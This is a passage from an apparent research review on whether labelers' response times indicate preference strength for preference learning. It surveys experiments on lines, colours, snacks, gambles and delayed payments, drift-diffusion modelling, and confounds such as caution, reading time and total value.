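Instructions can change one person's times just as much. In another experiment, experimenters told two observers to average 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the faintest motion. Stronger motion produced faster answers under all three instructions, but the estimated decision time on the faintest motion rose from 0.25 to 1.7 seconds, while times on the strongest motion hardly changed. An extra half-second therefore meant a large drop in strength under one instruction and a small drop under another. The association claim holds here, but the measurement claim holds only if the researcher knows how cautious the person is being.

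### Lines worth money

Duffy and Smith paid people according to the length of the line they chose, so stronger evidence also meant more money at stake, unlike in experiments where people judge 5% or 50% motion. Each of the 119 participants made 120 choices between two lines. The lines were 120 to 320 pixels long and differed by 1 to 40 pixels. Participants could see only one line at a time, but could click back and forth for as long as they liked. Each extra pixel was worth ten cents in some blocks of trials and five cents in others.

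The average response time fell by 0.129 seconds (standard error 0.006) for every pixel added to the gap, so the easiest pairs took about five seconds less than the hardest. This estimate comes from a straight-line regression, which measures the size of the relation but reveals little about its shape. (All of the paper's regressions show a negative relation, although its introduction describes it as positive.) People spent part of the extra time looking again, switching between the lines about four more times on the hardest pairs than on the easiest.

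Duffy and Smith (2025), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, also found that harder choices took longer, in a related experiment where people chose among two to six lines. People took 10.0 seconds on average when the choice was easy, 13.8 when it was medium and 16.1 when it was difficult. They picked the longest line 96%, 75% and 39% of the time, respectively.

Practice had a larger effect on response time than the gap. In the two-line experiment, people answered 0.064 seconds faster with each trial, or nearly eight seconds faster by the last trial than on the first. They also became slightly less accurate. A researcher who ignored the order of the trials could easily mistake an answer given late in the experiment for a strong preference. With the gap held constant, longer lines slowed people down by about 0.65 seconds per 100 pixels.

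The two pay rates help separate the value of a gap from its size, because doubling the rate doubles the value without changing what people see. A 20-pixel gap at ten cents a pixel is worth $2, as is a 40-pixel gap at five cents. According to the regression, people take about 2.6 seconds longer on the 20-pixel choice, though they would answer both equally fast if response time depended only on the money. The higher rate had no detectable effect on response time measured in seconds. On a logarithmic scale, it made people slightly slower, which Duffy and Smith interpret as extra effort.

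In this experiment, response times followed how easy the difference was to see and did not indicate how much it was worth. This is the same problem as with the misspelt word and the drug dose, but in real data. The theory could still be right if people judge amounts relative to what is currently on offer. The rate changed only every 20 trials, so doubling the pay might not have doubled the difference they felt. But a developer who logs response times can't observe that felt difference either.

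### Colours with learned values

Shevlin and colleagues' third study comes closer to preference, because the participants had to learn what the options were worth. Twelve colours were worth 1 to 12 points, in rainbow order. The order was reversed for half the participants, so no colour was better for everyone. People practised with feedback in blocks of 30 choices until they were right at least 70% of the time or had done six blocks. They then made 270 choices without feedback, each between two grids of six coloured squares, and earned a dollar for every 30 points beyond a fixed starting debt. The analysis covers 70 people.

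The study varied the total value of a pair while keeping the gap fixed. For example, one grid might add up to 33 points and the other to 42. Adding four points to every square gives 57 and 66, and subtracting four gives 9 and 18. The gap is nine points each time. If only the gap mattered, all three choices would take equally long.

People chose fastest between two valuable grids and slowest between two poor ones. Their accuracy also tended to be higher for the valuable grids. The fitted drift rose with the difference in points between the two grids, as the theory requires, but it rose more steeply when both grids were valuable.

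Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets, including this one. In the colour study, raising the total value by one standard deviation shortened response times by about 4%, a small effect that the gap between the options could not explain. The average across all the datasets was similar, but the effect disappeared when the options were numbers or gambles described in numbers. Accuracy showed no consistent change, except that people did worse with brighter stimuli when judging brightness. Response times can therefore differ between two sets of pairs even when people choose equally well in both. In labelling, people might choose faster between two excellent answers than between two poor ones, and a developer would wrongly infer a stronger preference.

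Expectations also affected response times. Before some blocks, Shevlin and colleagues told people whether the coming grids would have low, middle or high value. For middle-value grids, this information alone made people respond faster.

### From "which is larger" to "which do I prefer"

In the dots and lines experiments, the same person answered faster when the gap was larger. This might not hold for a labeler comparing texts, for several reasons.

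Dots tasks and choices between goods differ in how much a person gains by thinking longer. In a dots task, only a correct answer earns a reward, as *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards* notes, so it makes sense to keep watching a faint display. A person choosing between two goods receives whichever one they pick, so they have little reason to keep deliberating when the choice is close. For this reason, *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* argues that the drift-diffusion model is not an ideal description of choices about value.

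The lines experiment offers some reassurance here, because people spent longest on pairs that differed by one pixel, even though a mistake on those pairs cost them very little. People received the value of the line they chose, so choosing the worse one cost at most ten cents, and only if the computer drew that trial out of 60 for payment. The researchers then rounded the total up to the next 25 cents, so the mistake would often have cost nothing. Perhaps people couldn't tell in advance how close the lines were, or perhaps they wanted to get the answer right. The second explanation would not always apply to labelling. One of two lines is longer, but a labeller asked to choose between two kind and well-written condolence messages may decide that there is no right answer and quickly pick one.

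The length of the material is another obstacle. In the dots experiment, response times differed by only 0.44 seconds between no motion and strong motion. A labeler reading 250 words a minute needs 2.4 seconds to read ten extra words, more than five times that difference. Slower decisions can show larger effects, as the five seconds in the lines experiment suggest, but texts also vary by far more than ten words. Dots also supply evidence at a steady rate, which is what a constant drift means. A text may contain nothing useful for three paragraphs and then settle the matter in one sentence, so the decision time depends on where that sentence is.

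The dots and lines experiments also tie value to visibility, since a larger gap is always easier to see. Only changing the pay rate separated the two, and response times didn't follow value in that case. These results give good reason to expect faster answers to go with stronger preferences when one person compares short items whose differences are about equally easy to notice. They give much less reason to expect this across a mixed set of prompts, where some important differences are hard to find. Choices among foods and other goods that people already value come closer to real preference, but the researcher has to estimate the strength of those preferences.

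### A toy experiment with texts

None of the experiments described above uses text, but it would be simple to build one that does on the same principle. It could use eight pieces of advice about caring for an invented houseplant, the marrowleaf, such as turning the pot on Sundays or watering it with cold tea. Each piece of advice is worth between 1 and 8 points. The experimenter assigns the points at random for each labeler, so the value of the advice doesn't depend on how sensible it sounds or how easy it is to spot. Labelers learn the points by choosing between pieces of advice and seeing what each was worth, until they choose correctly at least 90% of the time.

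They then compare short answers to the question "How do I look after a marrowleaf?" Each answer contains one piece of advice, and the rest is filler about the plant's appearance, worth nothing. The screen never shows the points, because people seem to handle printed numbers differently. The labeler earns the points of the answer they choose. Nine pairs are enough:

| Gap in points | Pairs |
|---|---|
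| 1 | 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 7 and 8 |
| 3 | 1 and 4, 3 and 6, 5 and 8 |
| 5 | 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8 |

At every gap, the answers are worth 4.5 points on average, so the effect of total value that Shevlin and colleagues found can't be mistaken for an effect of the gap. Each gap also has one pair with the worst answer and one with the best. Otherwise, labelers could choose quickly in the large-gap pairs just by spotting the 8-point answer.

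Every pair has a short version, with two 15-word answers, and a long version, with two 45-word answers. The long version takes about 14 seconds longer to read. Because each gap appears equally often at each length, reading time can't create a relation between gap and response time, though it can hide one. The advice appears at a random place in the text, so that labelers have to look for it.

Each labeler judges every version of every pair ten times, which takes 180 judgements and about 45 minutes of reading. The filler and the left-right order change each time so that the repeats are hard to recognise. Smith and Duffy, in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs About Imperfect Perception*, used line lengths to present the same paid choice repeatedly without making the repetition obvious. The repeats average out the large random variation in single response times and show how consistently the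 labeler chooses. Their order has to be random because practice alone could otherwise produce the expected result.

The labeler must choose one of the answers and can't declare a tie. In *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024), people could say they were indifferent between two lines, and they took longer to do so than to choose the worse line. A tie button would therefore remove many of the slowest answers from the closest pairs and make the remaining choices look too fast.

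There should be no deadline either. *Phantom controllers* describes an experiment in which people had 750 milliseconds to choose between pairs of abstract images whose values they had learned. The researchers who ran it argued that people would do best to lower their boundary when the values were close, since they might otherwise miss the deadline. A lower boundary would speed up the answers to these close choices, which ought to be slow.

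Some labelers will stop paying attention. Bian, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*, model people as switching between an engaged state and a lapsed state in which they guess, and note that unusually short response times may indicate lapses. Guesses are equally likely at every gap, so they would weaken a real relation between gap and response time. Before collecting data, the experimenter should set a minimum time below which nobody could have read enough to choose, and report the results with and without answers faster than that minimum.

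Finally, half of the blocks should pay twice as much per point, as they did in the lines experiment. The texts stay the same, but the labeler gains twice as much by choosing correctly.

Before looking at the times, the experimenter has to check that labelers choose more accurately as the gap grows. If they don't, they haven't learned the values and the experiment can't test the claim. If they do, the association claim predicts that the same labeler will answer faster at a gap of 3 than at 1, and faster still at 5, for both short and long texts. Finding this pattern in most labelers would confirm the claim for texts of this kind. Finding it only in the average, because of a few labelers, would not, since the claim is about each person.

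The claim would fail if accuracy improved as the gap widened but times stayed level or rose at both lengths. Times that rose with the gap would fit Gonçalves's model, in which people give up quickly on choices that look too hard. Level times would refute the claim only if the experiment could have detected an effect of reasonable size. Suppose one labeler's times for texts of the same length have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. With 40 labelers, the difference between gaps of 1 and 5 at each length would have a standard error of about 0.2 seconds, or somewhat more if labelers differ in how much the gap affects them. That is precise enough to rule out a speed-up of half a second, roughly the size of the effect with moving dots.

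The results could also be mixed. If the relation between preference strength and response time held for the short texts but not the long ones, preference strength would affect decision time, but variation in reading time would hide the effect in ordinary logs. If a larger gap in points made labelers faster but double pay didn't, the times would reflect how easily labelers could tell the answers apart, as in the lines experiment. A developer could then use slow answers to identify pairs that labelers found hard to tell apart, but couldn't use fast ones to find the mistakes that matter most.

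## Laboratory choices with recorded times: foods, gambles and delayed payments

When people choose between snacks or between gambles, researchers estimate preference strength either by asking them to rate the options beforehand or by fitting a formula to their choices. Papers on preference learning cite both kinds of experiment in support of the drift-diffusion model. Ratings give better evidence because they are collected separately from the choices.

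### Snacks that people rated beforehand

In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) recruited 39 students who regularly ate snacks such as potato chips and candy bars, and asked them not to eat for three hours. The students rated 70 foods from −10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat each one at the end of the experiment. They then made 100 choices between photographs of two foods, pressing an arrow key whenever they were ready. Afterwards they ate the food they had picked in one randomly selected trial, so they had a reason to choose what they wanted.

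People answered 0.211 seconds faster on average for each extra point of difference between the two foods' ratings. At that rate, they would choose about a second faster with a five-point gap than with no gap. Because they rated the foods first and one at a time, a slow or careless choice couldn't affect the ratings. This is good evidence for the association claim in choices that involve real preferences.

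However, the experiment left out the strongest preferences. The researchers removed foods with negative ratings and analysed only pairs rated at most five points apart. People picked the higher-rated food only 78% of the time, so the experiment had few of the one-sided pairs for which response times should help most.

Ratings can also go out of date. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalyses an experiment in which 30 people first stated how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They came to value the snacks differently during the choices that followed, so their opening bids were an imperfect guide to their later preferences. Errors like this usually make the relation between preference strength and response speed look weaker than it is.

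In *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) studied much faster decisions. Eight students rated 50 foods from −2 to 2 and then made 750 choices in each of two sessions. Two pictures appeared for a fiftieth of a second, and the students answered by looking left or right. In one session they answered only when they were sure, and in the other as quickly as possible. A seven-parameter version of the drift-diffusion model, with a drift proportional to the difference in ratings, closely fit the choices and times in both sessions. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tested the model on choices about value before.

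As with the moving dots, response times were hard to compare between situations or people. Under time pressure, the average response time fell from 0.574 to 0.426 seconds because the students had become less careful, not because their preferences had grown stronger. The share of choices that matched their ratings fell from 83% to 76%. Without time pressure, the slowest student took 0.81 seconds on average and chose the higher-rated food 98% of the time, while the fastest took 0.44 seconds and chose it 76% of the time.

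Without time pressure, five of the eight students were slower when they mistakenly chose the lower-rated food than when they chose the higher-rated one. Pooling all the students' answers makes mistakes look faster, with an average of 0.552 seconds against 0.578 for choices of the higher-rated food, because the quicker students made more of the mistakes. A developer couldn't detect this from a log that doesn't identify the labelers.

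### Gambles, delayed payments and sharing money

In most of the other studies, researchers estimate preference strength from the choices themselves. In one of the datasets that Konovalov and Krajbich analysed, 41 people each made 216 choices between $25 straight away and a larger sum later. The researchers assumed that *x* dollars in *D* days are worth x/(1 + kD) dollars today, where *k* measures impatience. They then found the value of *k* that best matched each person's choices.

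Each offer also has a value of *k* at which someone would be indifferent. For $50 in 50 days, this value is 0.02, because 50/(1 + 50 × 0.02) is 25. Konovalov and Krajbich measured the strength of a preference by the distance between the offer's indifference value and the person's own *k*.

Konovalov and Krajbich used the same approach for gambles and for dividing money with a stranger. For gambles, the unknown number is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, and for dividing money it is how much the person dislikes inequality. In every dataset, people answered more slowly the closer they were to indifference. The estimated effects were between 4.4 and 9.9 times their standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Konovalov and Krajbich cite a 2005 study by Moffatt among the earlier evidence for this slowing, and again when they warn that complexity and the size of the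 stakes may also affect response times.

*Four converging measures of temporal discounting* reports that people chose more slowly near indifference at both short and long delays. When the delayed reward was $100 in a month, they took 5.9 seconds on average at their indifference point and 2.8 seconds on their other choices. When it was $100 in 25 years, they took 2.5 and 0.9 seconds. An evenly balanced choice at the 25-year delay therefore took less time than an ordinary choice at the one-month delay. Anyone who compared response times across delays would wrongly conclude that the balanced choice reflected the stronger preference.

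In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, people deciding how to share money answered faster when the fitted utility difference was larger, whether they had unlimited time or had to hurry. When they had to wait ten seconds before answering, the relation was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Many had probably decided before the ten seconds were up, so their recorded times didn't measure how long they took to decide. A labelling form that locked its buttons for a minimum reading time would hide decision times in the same way.

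### The problem with fitting strength to choices

In these studies, researchers estimate preference strength from people's choices and then compare the estimates with the times of the same choices. The estimates don't use the times, so if people answered at random speeds, no relation would appear. But a preference counts as weak if the person's choices on similar offers are hard to predict. The studies therefore show that people answer faster when their choices are more predictable, which may not mean that they care more.

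A participant who struggles to imagine delays of more than 100 days may hesitate over those offers and choose erratically, even though the money matters a great deal to them. The formula has no term for this difficulty, so the fitting procedure tends to place the person near indifference. The same problem arose with the badly written pension answers.

Fitting the formula to half the trials and checking it against the response times in the other half wouldn't solve this problem, because the participant would hesitate over long delays in both halves. Asking the participant beforehand how much they valued each payment might solve it.

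The fitted strengths also depend on how the researcher defines distance. For someone whose *k* is 0.01, $50 in 50 days is worth $33.33 today, which is $8.33 more than the immediate $25. An offer of $28.50 in seven days is worth $26.64, only $1.64 more than the $25. Both offers have an indifference point of 0.02, so the two preferences are equally strong by Konovalov and Krajbich's distance. But the first is about five times as strong if strength is measured by the difference in value.

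The snack experiments don't have this circularity, and closer choices take longer in them too, so the pattern in the fitted studies is unlikely to be just an artefact. The fitted studies extend the pattern to more kinds of decision, but they add less independent support than a reader might expect from their number.

### Working back from times to preferences

Konovalov and Krajbich also tried to infer preferences from response times. In one experiment, all 61 participants first chose between nothing and a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. Forty-four refused the gamble, and an analyst can't tell from this choice alone which of them was most averse to losses.

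Among the 44 people who refused the gamble, those who refused faster tended to be more loss-averse, as estimated from all 30 of each person's choices (rank correlation 0.43). If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the faster of two people picked at random from this group would be the more loss-averse about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a fairly direct test of the inference about Anne and Bob, and it suggests that the inference is somewhat better than chance but often wrong. Among the 17 people who accepted the gamble, the correlation was similar but could have been due to chance.

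Response times were also informative on the most one-sided questions, where most people chose the same option, so their choices give almost no information about how they differ. Konovalov and Krajbich took a few of these questions from each dataset and looked only at the people who gave the popular answer. The correlations between their median times and their fitted preferences ranged from 0.50 to 0.84. Each group had only 19 to 26 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

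The researchers then estimated each person's preferences without using the choices. They took the slowest tenth of the person's answers, worked out which preference would make someone indifferent on each of those questions, and averaged the results. The correlation between these estimates and the estimates from choices was 0.71 for delayed payments, 0.64 for gambles, and 0.44 and 0.56 for the two measures of sharing.

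This simple method did better than fitting a drift-diffusion model to all the times with shared settings for caution and non-decision time. The drift-diffusion fit gave correlations between 0.36 and 0.57. Konovalov and Krajbich explain that quick answers can occur at any preference strength, while very slow ones occur almost only near indifference. The earlier drift-diffusion calculations showed the same asymmetry.

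The circularity has the opposite effect in these comparisons. The researchers treat the estimate from choices as the truth, so if response times contained information that the choices lacked, the estimate from times would move away from this supposed truth and score worse. The correlations show how well times can replace choices, but researchers have to predict something new to find out whether times add anything.

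### How much the times improve predictions

Asking the same question twice can show whether slower answers are less stable. In two of Konovalov and Krajbich's datasets, people were asked twice to choose between the same options. For delayed payments, the median time of the first answer was 1.36 seconds when people later reversed their choice and 1.17 seconds when they repeated it. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. Slower first answers still predicted more reversals after the researchers controlled for the fitted difference in value, so the times held information about reversals that the fitted preferences didn't.

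Most slow answers still matched the person's fitted preferences, so a developer who discarded the slower half of the labels would lose mostly good ones. When the researchers split each person's gamble choices into a slower and a faster half, the fitted preferences matched 80% of the slow choices and 89% of the fast ones. For delayed payments, the figures were 71% and 79%.

In 2025, Echenique and colleagues tested whether response times help predict unseen choices. They used data that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019, in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between a smaller sum now and $10 after a delay. For each person, they trained models on the first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. Each model learned only two weights, one for money and one for delay.

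The version with response times minimises the average of

t·g²/2 − z·g

where *t* is the response time, *z* is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and *g* is the model's estimate of the drift relative to the boundary. For a single answer, this is smallest when *g* equals z/t. A choice of the first option after one second therefore pulls the estimate towards 1, and the same choice after four seconds pulls it towards 0.25. Over many answers to the same pair, the estimate approaches the average choice divided by the average time, which is the ratio derived earlier from the drift-diffusion model.

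The model that used response times predicted 6.27% of the new choices wrongly, and the model that used choices alone predicted 7.54% wrongly. This is a sixth fewer errors, but only about one extra correct prediction in every 80. The choices-only model left little room for improvement because it had 100 choices from each person to estimate two weights.

Some of the gain may not come from the times. The choices-only model uses the usual logistic penalty, so the two models differ in their formulas as well as their data. Shuffling the times, as described earlier, would show which difference mattered.

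The times had a more noticeable effect on the estimates. For almost 90% of people, the model with times gave a higher discount factor, meaning that waiting reduced a payment's value less. Echenique and colleagues consider these estimates more credible because the model predicts choices better. But a gain of 1.3 percentage points is weak evidence that the usual method makes most people look too impatient.

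They also report that the model predicts response times well, because 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. That share is too high, since only about 82% of decision times fall within that range in a drift-diffusion model with zero drift. Real times seem to have varied less than the model predicted, perhaps because each one included a fairly constant period for seeing the offer and pressing a key.

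In 2026, Echenique and colleagues published a second analysis of the same experiment, covering 13,793 choices by 98 people. It is closer to labelling because it pools the answers and ignores who gave them. The researchers tried to recover the group's average weights for money and delay. They scored each method by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between its estimate and the target and equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.

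With 5,000 choices, the method that used response times reached about 0.998, while the method that used only choices levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. As angles, these are errors of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees. Collecting more choices didn't seem to close the gap, which fits the theory that pooling people with different preferences biases the choice-only estimate.

The target was an average of Bradley–Terry estimates, one fitted to each person's choices. People who choose more consistently get larger weights under that model, so they count for more in the average, whether they care more or are more careful. The method that uses response times also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but the eight students in Milosavljevic and colleagues' experiment clearly differed in how carefully they chose, even with the same instructions.

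Other studies report gains with different tasks and models. In *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, Clithero (2018) predicted choices in one setting from data collected in another, which is harder than predicting more choices of the same kind. Konovalov and Krajbich note that he improved predictions of food choices by using a drift-diffusion model with response times. The usual alternative, a logistic model, uses only the choices.

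*Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* makes a similar comparison in several consumer-choice experiments. The drift-diffusion model predicted choices better than a standard logit model, and its advantage was larger for new consumers than for further choices by the same people. That would be useful to developers, who want a reward model to reflect the preferences of people who never labelled anything. However, as in Echenique and colleagues' comparison, the drift-diffusion model had both extra data and a different structure.

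Shvartsman and colleagues (2024), in *Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences*, added response times to Gaussian processes, a more flexible kind of model. A Gaussian process estimates an option's value from similar options, so the analyst doesn't have to specify a formula such as x/(1 + kD). The researchers used two methods, stacking one Gaussian process on another and approximating the drift-diffusion model. They report better estimates of hidden values and better predictions on held-out data. Their result suggests that response times can help even when the analyst doesn't know the shape of people's preferences, as with texts.

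### Can people read preferences from speed?

In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) tested the common intuition that a quick "yes" shows more enthusiasm than a hesitant one. They showed 415 viewers films of a person who took 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between items in two bowls. The viewers rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference).

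Each extra second of response time lowered the judged preference by 2.87 points, so the fitted average was about 36 after three seconds and 19 after nine. About a tenth of the viewers gave the maximum regardless of the time.

In a second experiment, 478 viewers used speed to predict a choice they hadn't seen. They watched someone choose A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine. The two choices don't reveal whether the person prefers B or C, but the slower one suggests that C was closer to A in appeal. Viewers slightly favoured C, putting the slider at 58 out of 100 on average, where 50 meant that both choices were equally likely. In conditions where the observed choices alone settled the answer, the average was 72 to 75.

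The viewers also considered whether the researchers had described the person as careful or careless, since a careless person may answer quickly without a strong preference. A log of response times doesn't include such a description.

These experiments show what people believe about speed, but they can't show whether the belief is true. The researchers set how long the person in the films took to choose, and the choices reflected no real preference. So even if "fast means strong" seems obvious to most people, that isn't extra evidence for it.

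In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) had 16 people choose between ways of dividing points between themselves and someone else. Another 46 people watched recordings of 12 decisions by each of the 16 and estimated how selfish or generous each person was. Because the decisions were real, the researchers could check these estimates. The observers always saw the two options and, depending on the condition, also saw the choices, the response times, both or neither.

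| What observers saw | Rank correlation with the person's actual preference |
|---|---|
| Neither choices nor times | 0.13 |
| Times only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.84 |

Observers who saw only response times could tell generous people from selfish ones to some extent. Under the same normality assumption as before, they would rank two people correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 82% when they saw choices. Adding times to choices made no difference to their estimates, and no detectable difference to their predictions of four further choices by each person.

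The response times contained more information than the observers used. When the researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to the times alone, its estimates correlated with those from choices at 0.83, although the model used the whole task and the observers saw only 12 decisions per person.

Twelve choices on varied questions also reveal a lot about a single preference, which leaves little for response times to add. Response times might still help more when there is only one choice per question. But in this experiment they supported the association claim and not the added-information claim.

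### What the laboratory tasks have in common

The experiments differ in what people chose between, but the tasks themselves are similar.

| Study | What appeared on the screen | Choices per person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajbich and colleagues | Two food photographs | 100 | None |
| Milosavljevic and colleagues | Two food photographs, for 0.02 seconds | 1,500 over two sessions | None, but half under instructions to hurry |
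| Konovalov and Krajbich, gambles | A sure amount and a gamble | 30 or 276 | None |
| Konovalov and Krajbich, delayed payments | An amount, then a delay | 216 | 3 seconds |
| Konovalov and Krajbich, sharing | Two divisions of money | 120 | 10 seconds |

People could take in a photograph or a few numbers almost at once, and they answered with one key press or one glance. Non-decision time was therefore short and probably similar from trial to trial. In both food experiments, people had to look at the centre of the screen before the pictures appeared, so the clock started when they were ready. A labeler who opens a pair of long answers may still be thinking about the previous pair when the clock starts.

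The many similar trials also matter because they let researchers estimate each person's usual speed. Participants could settle into a routine too, since they weighed the same few things in every trial, such as money and delay. But a labeler may judge a poem and then a piece of computer code, and has to work out each time what makes one answer better.

Finally, most participants had a personal stake in their choices, because they ate the snack or received the money from a trial that the researchers drew at random. Labelers don't receive the option they choose, so they have less reason to think carefully when two options are close. If they know that a fast click counts as a strong preference, they could also change their speed on purpose. Konovalov and Krajbich raise this possibility for customers who want to hide how much they value a product.

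Konovalov and Krajbich caution that their results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, because people in their experiments took only one to three seconds on average. In a more complex decision, a long response time might mean that someone has thought carefully and is now sure of the answer. Researchers could then disagree about whether a slow answer came from a well-informed person or from someone with no idea which option was better.

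## What else makes people answer fast or slowly

A fast answer may not come from a strong preference, even if strong preferences usually produce fast answers. Suppose a labeler has a strong preference in 20 of every 100 pairs. They answer 16 of those 20 within five seconds, but they also answer 24 of the other 80 that quickly. They are fast on 80% of the pairs where they have a strong preference and only 30% of the rest, yet only 16 of their 40 fast answers come from strong preferences. A fast answer therefore raises the chance of a strong preference from 20% to 40%, but a developer who treated every fast answer as a strong preference would be wrong 60% of the time.

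Psychologists call this kind of reasoning reverse inference, because it goes from a measurement back to the mental process that may have produced it. In *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on a paper of the same name, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) object to its use in research on fairness. They point out that a fast decision isn't necessarily intuitive, even though intuitive decisions may well be fast.

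### Fast choices and intuitive choices

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, tested this objection with experiments. They were criticizing studies based on dual-process theories, which hold that people decide either by a quick, automatic process or by slow deliberation. If people were faster to share money than to keep it, for instance, researchers concluded that generosity was intuitive.

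Krajbich and colleagues argue that differences in response time can come from the options the experimenter chose to offer. They imagine an experiment on whether people instinctively prefer ale or bourbon. If the experimenter offers fine ales and cheap bourbons, people will usually choose ale, and choose it quickly because the preference is strong. If the experimenter offers cheap ales and fine bourbons, people will usually choose bourbon, and quickly. In the same way, labelers might choose refusals faster than helpful answers only because the developer collected many pairs in which the helpful answer was plainly dangerous.

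In their first experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between a division of money that favoured themselves and one that was more generous to someone else. Selfish choices took 2.82 seconds on average and generous ones 3.10 seconds, but the researchers detected no difference in speed when they compared choices with equal utility differences. People chose selfishly 64% of the time, so the experiment contained more choices in which they strongly preferred the selfish option. The faster average for selfish choices therefore doesn't show that selfishness is intuitive. The more often someone chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were relative to their selfish ones (correlation 0.6).

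The researchers then deliberately produced a misleading result, using the 41 people who chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. Across all 216 choices per person, choosing the $25 took about as long as choosing to wait. They next kept only 140 choices per person, selected to make the immediate payment look attractive. People took the $25 in 68% of these, and they were about a tenth of a second faster when they took it than when they chose to wait. Someone who saw only this subset could have concluded that impatience is instinctive.

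The last experiment changed the strength of the preference directly. Each of 175 students received 40 units of money and decided how much to contribute to a group of four. Every unit contributed paid 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units to each member, including the giver, so giving was expensive at the lowest rate and cheap at the highest. Rand, Greene and Nowak had earlier used the middle rate, found that people who decided faster gave more, and concluded that cooperation was intuitive.

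| Paid to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half of participants gave less than the slower half when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference at the middle rate could be due to chance. If cooperation were simply the fast, intuitive response, the faster half should have given more at every rate.

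In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated preference strength from the choices, which is circular. The contribution experiment avoids this because the researchers set how attractive giving was. But it compares different people, some of whom may be quick at everything.

Krajbich and colleagues attribute all these differences in speed to preference strength, so their results support the association claim. But their argument also applies to inferring a strong preference from a fast answer, because preference strength is only one of several factors that affect speed.

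### Caution

In the drift-diffusion model, a more cautious labeler has a higher boundary. The formulas given earlier produce these average decision times for a hasty labeler and a cautious one:

| | Utility difference of 0.5 | Utility difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty labeler (boundary 1) | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Cautious labeler (boundary 2) | 3.05 | 1.00 |

The hasty labeler takes 0.92 units of time when the utility difference is 0.5, and the cautious labeler takes 1.00 when the difference is 2. The second preference is four times as strong, but a developer who compared only the times would conclude that it was slightly weaker.

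Repeated choices would correct the order, because the hasty labeler would choose the better answer 73% of the time and the cautious one almost always. Dividing the average choice by the average time, as Sawarni and colleagues do, also gets the order right. But it makes the cautious labeler's preference look only twice as strong as the hasty labeler's, because the ratio measures the utility difference relative to the boundary.

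Comparing each labeler only with themselves solves the problem in this table, where both rows show a shorter time for the stronger preference. This works because each labeler keeps the same boundary throughout. But a single labeler who was cautious about medical questions and hasty about jokes could produce all four times, and a mild preference between two jokes would then look stronger than a firm one between two diagnoses.

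### Reading time and the quality of both answers

Kaufmann and colleagues list many influences on response time, including caution, fatigue, boredom, experience, pay and the difficulty of the text. An influence unrelated to preference strength only adds noise, which shrinks as the developer averages over more answers. But an influence that makes people consistently faster or slower on certain kinds of pairs biases estimates of preference strength, and collecting more data doesn't remove that bias.

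In real labelling data, people take longer to respond to longer texts. This only adds noise if strong preferences are equally common among long and short texts. But if a dataset's long texts are mostly legal questions and its short ones mostly jokes, response times will make labellers seem to care less about law than about jokes.

Subtracting an estimated reading time from each response time doesn't reliably correct for text length if the estimate assumes a standard reading speed. Suppose a labeler who reads 200 words a minute spends 30 seconds reading a 100-word pair and 8 seconds deciding, because their preference is weak. They then spend 90 seconds reading a 300-word pair and 3 seconds deciding, because their preference is strong. If the developer assumes a speed of 250 words a minute, the corrected times are 14 and 21 seconds, and the strong preference still looks like the weaker one.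 Using the labeler's own speed would fix this example, but Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people may skim or skip parts of long texts, so even one person's speed may vary.

Texts of equal length can also differ in complexity. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) cites earlier research in which people took longer to choose when gambles had more possible outcomes. Ten lines of a contract can likewise take longer to judge than ten lines of a letter, and controlling for the number of words won't remove that difference.

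The quality of both answers matters too, because people often choose faster between two good options than between two poor ones. The colour experiment described earlier showed this with the gap between the options held constant. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* reports two studies in which people learned each option's value from experience. A higher total value for a pair shortened their response times about as much as a larger difference in value did.

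*Explicit value cues and response caution in value-based decisions* reports the same effect for snack foods, abstract art and stimuli whose values people had learned, as long as people didn't know what range of values was coming. But the 29 people in *Dissociable roles of cortical excitation-inhibition balance during patch-leaving versus value-guided decisions* showed no significant effect of total value, although they answered faster when the difference in value was larger. The effect seems common but not universal, which fits Pirrone and colleagues' reanalysis.

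The experiment in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards* can't show whether people answer faster because the rewards are larger or because the gap between them is wider. People took 3.71 seconds on average when rewards were high and 3.96 seconds when they were low, but the experiment scaled the rewards, and scaling up two rewards also widens the gap between them.

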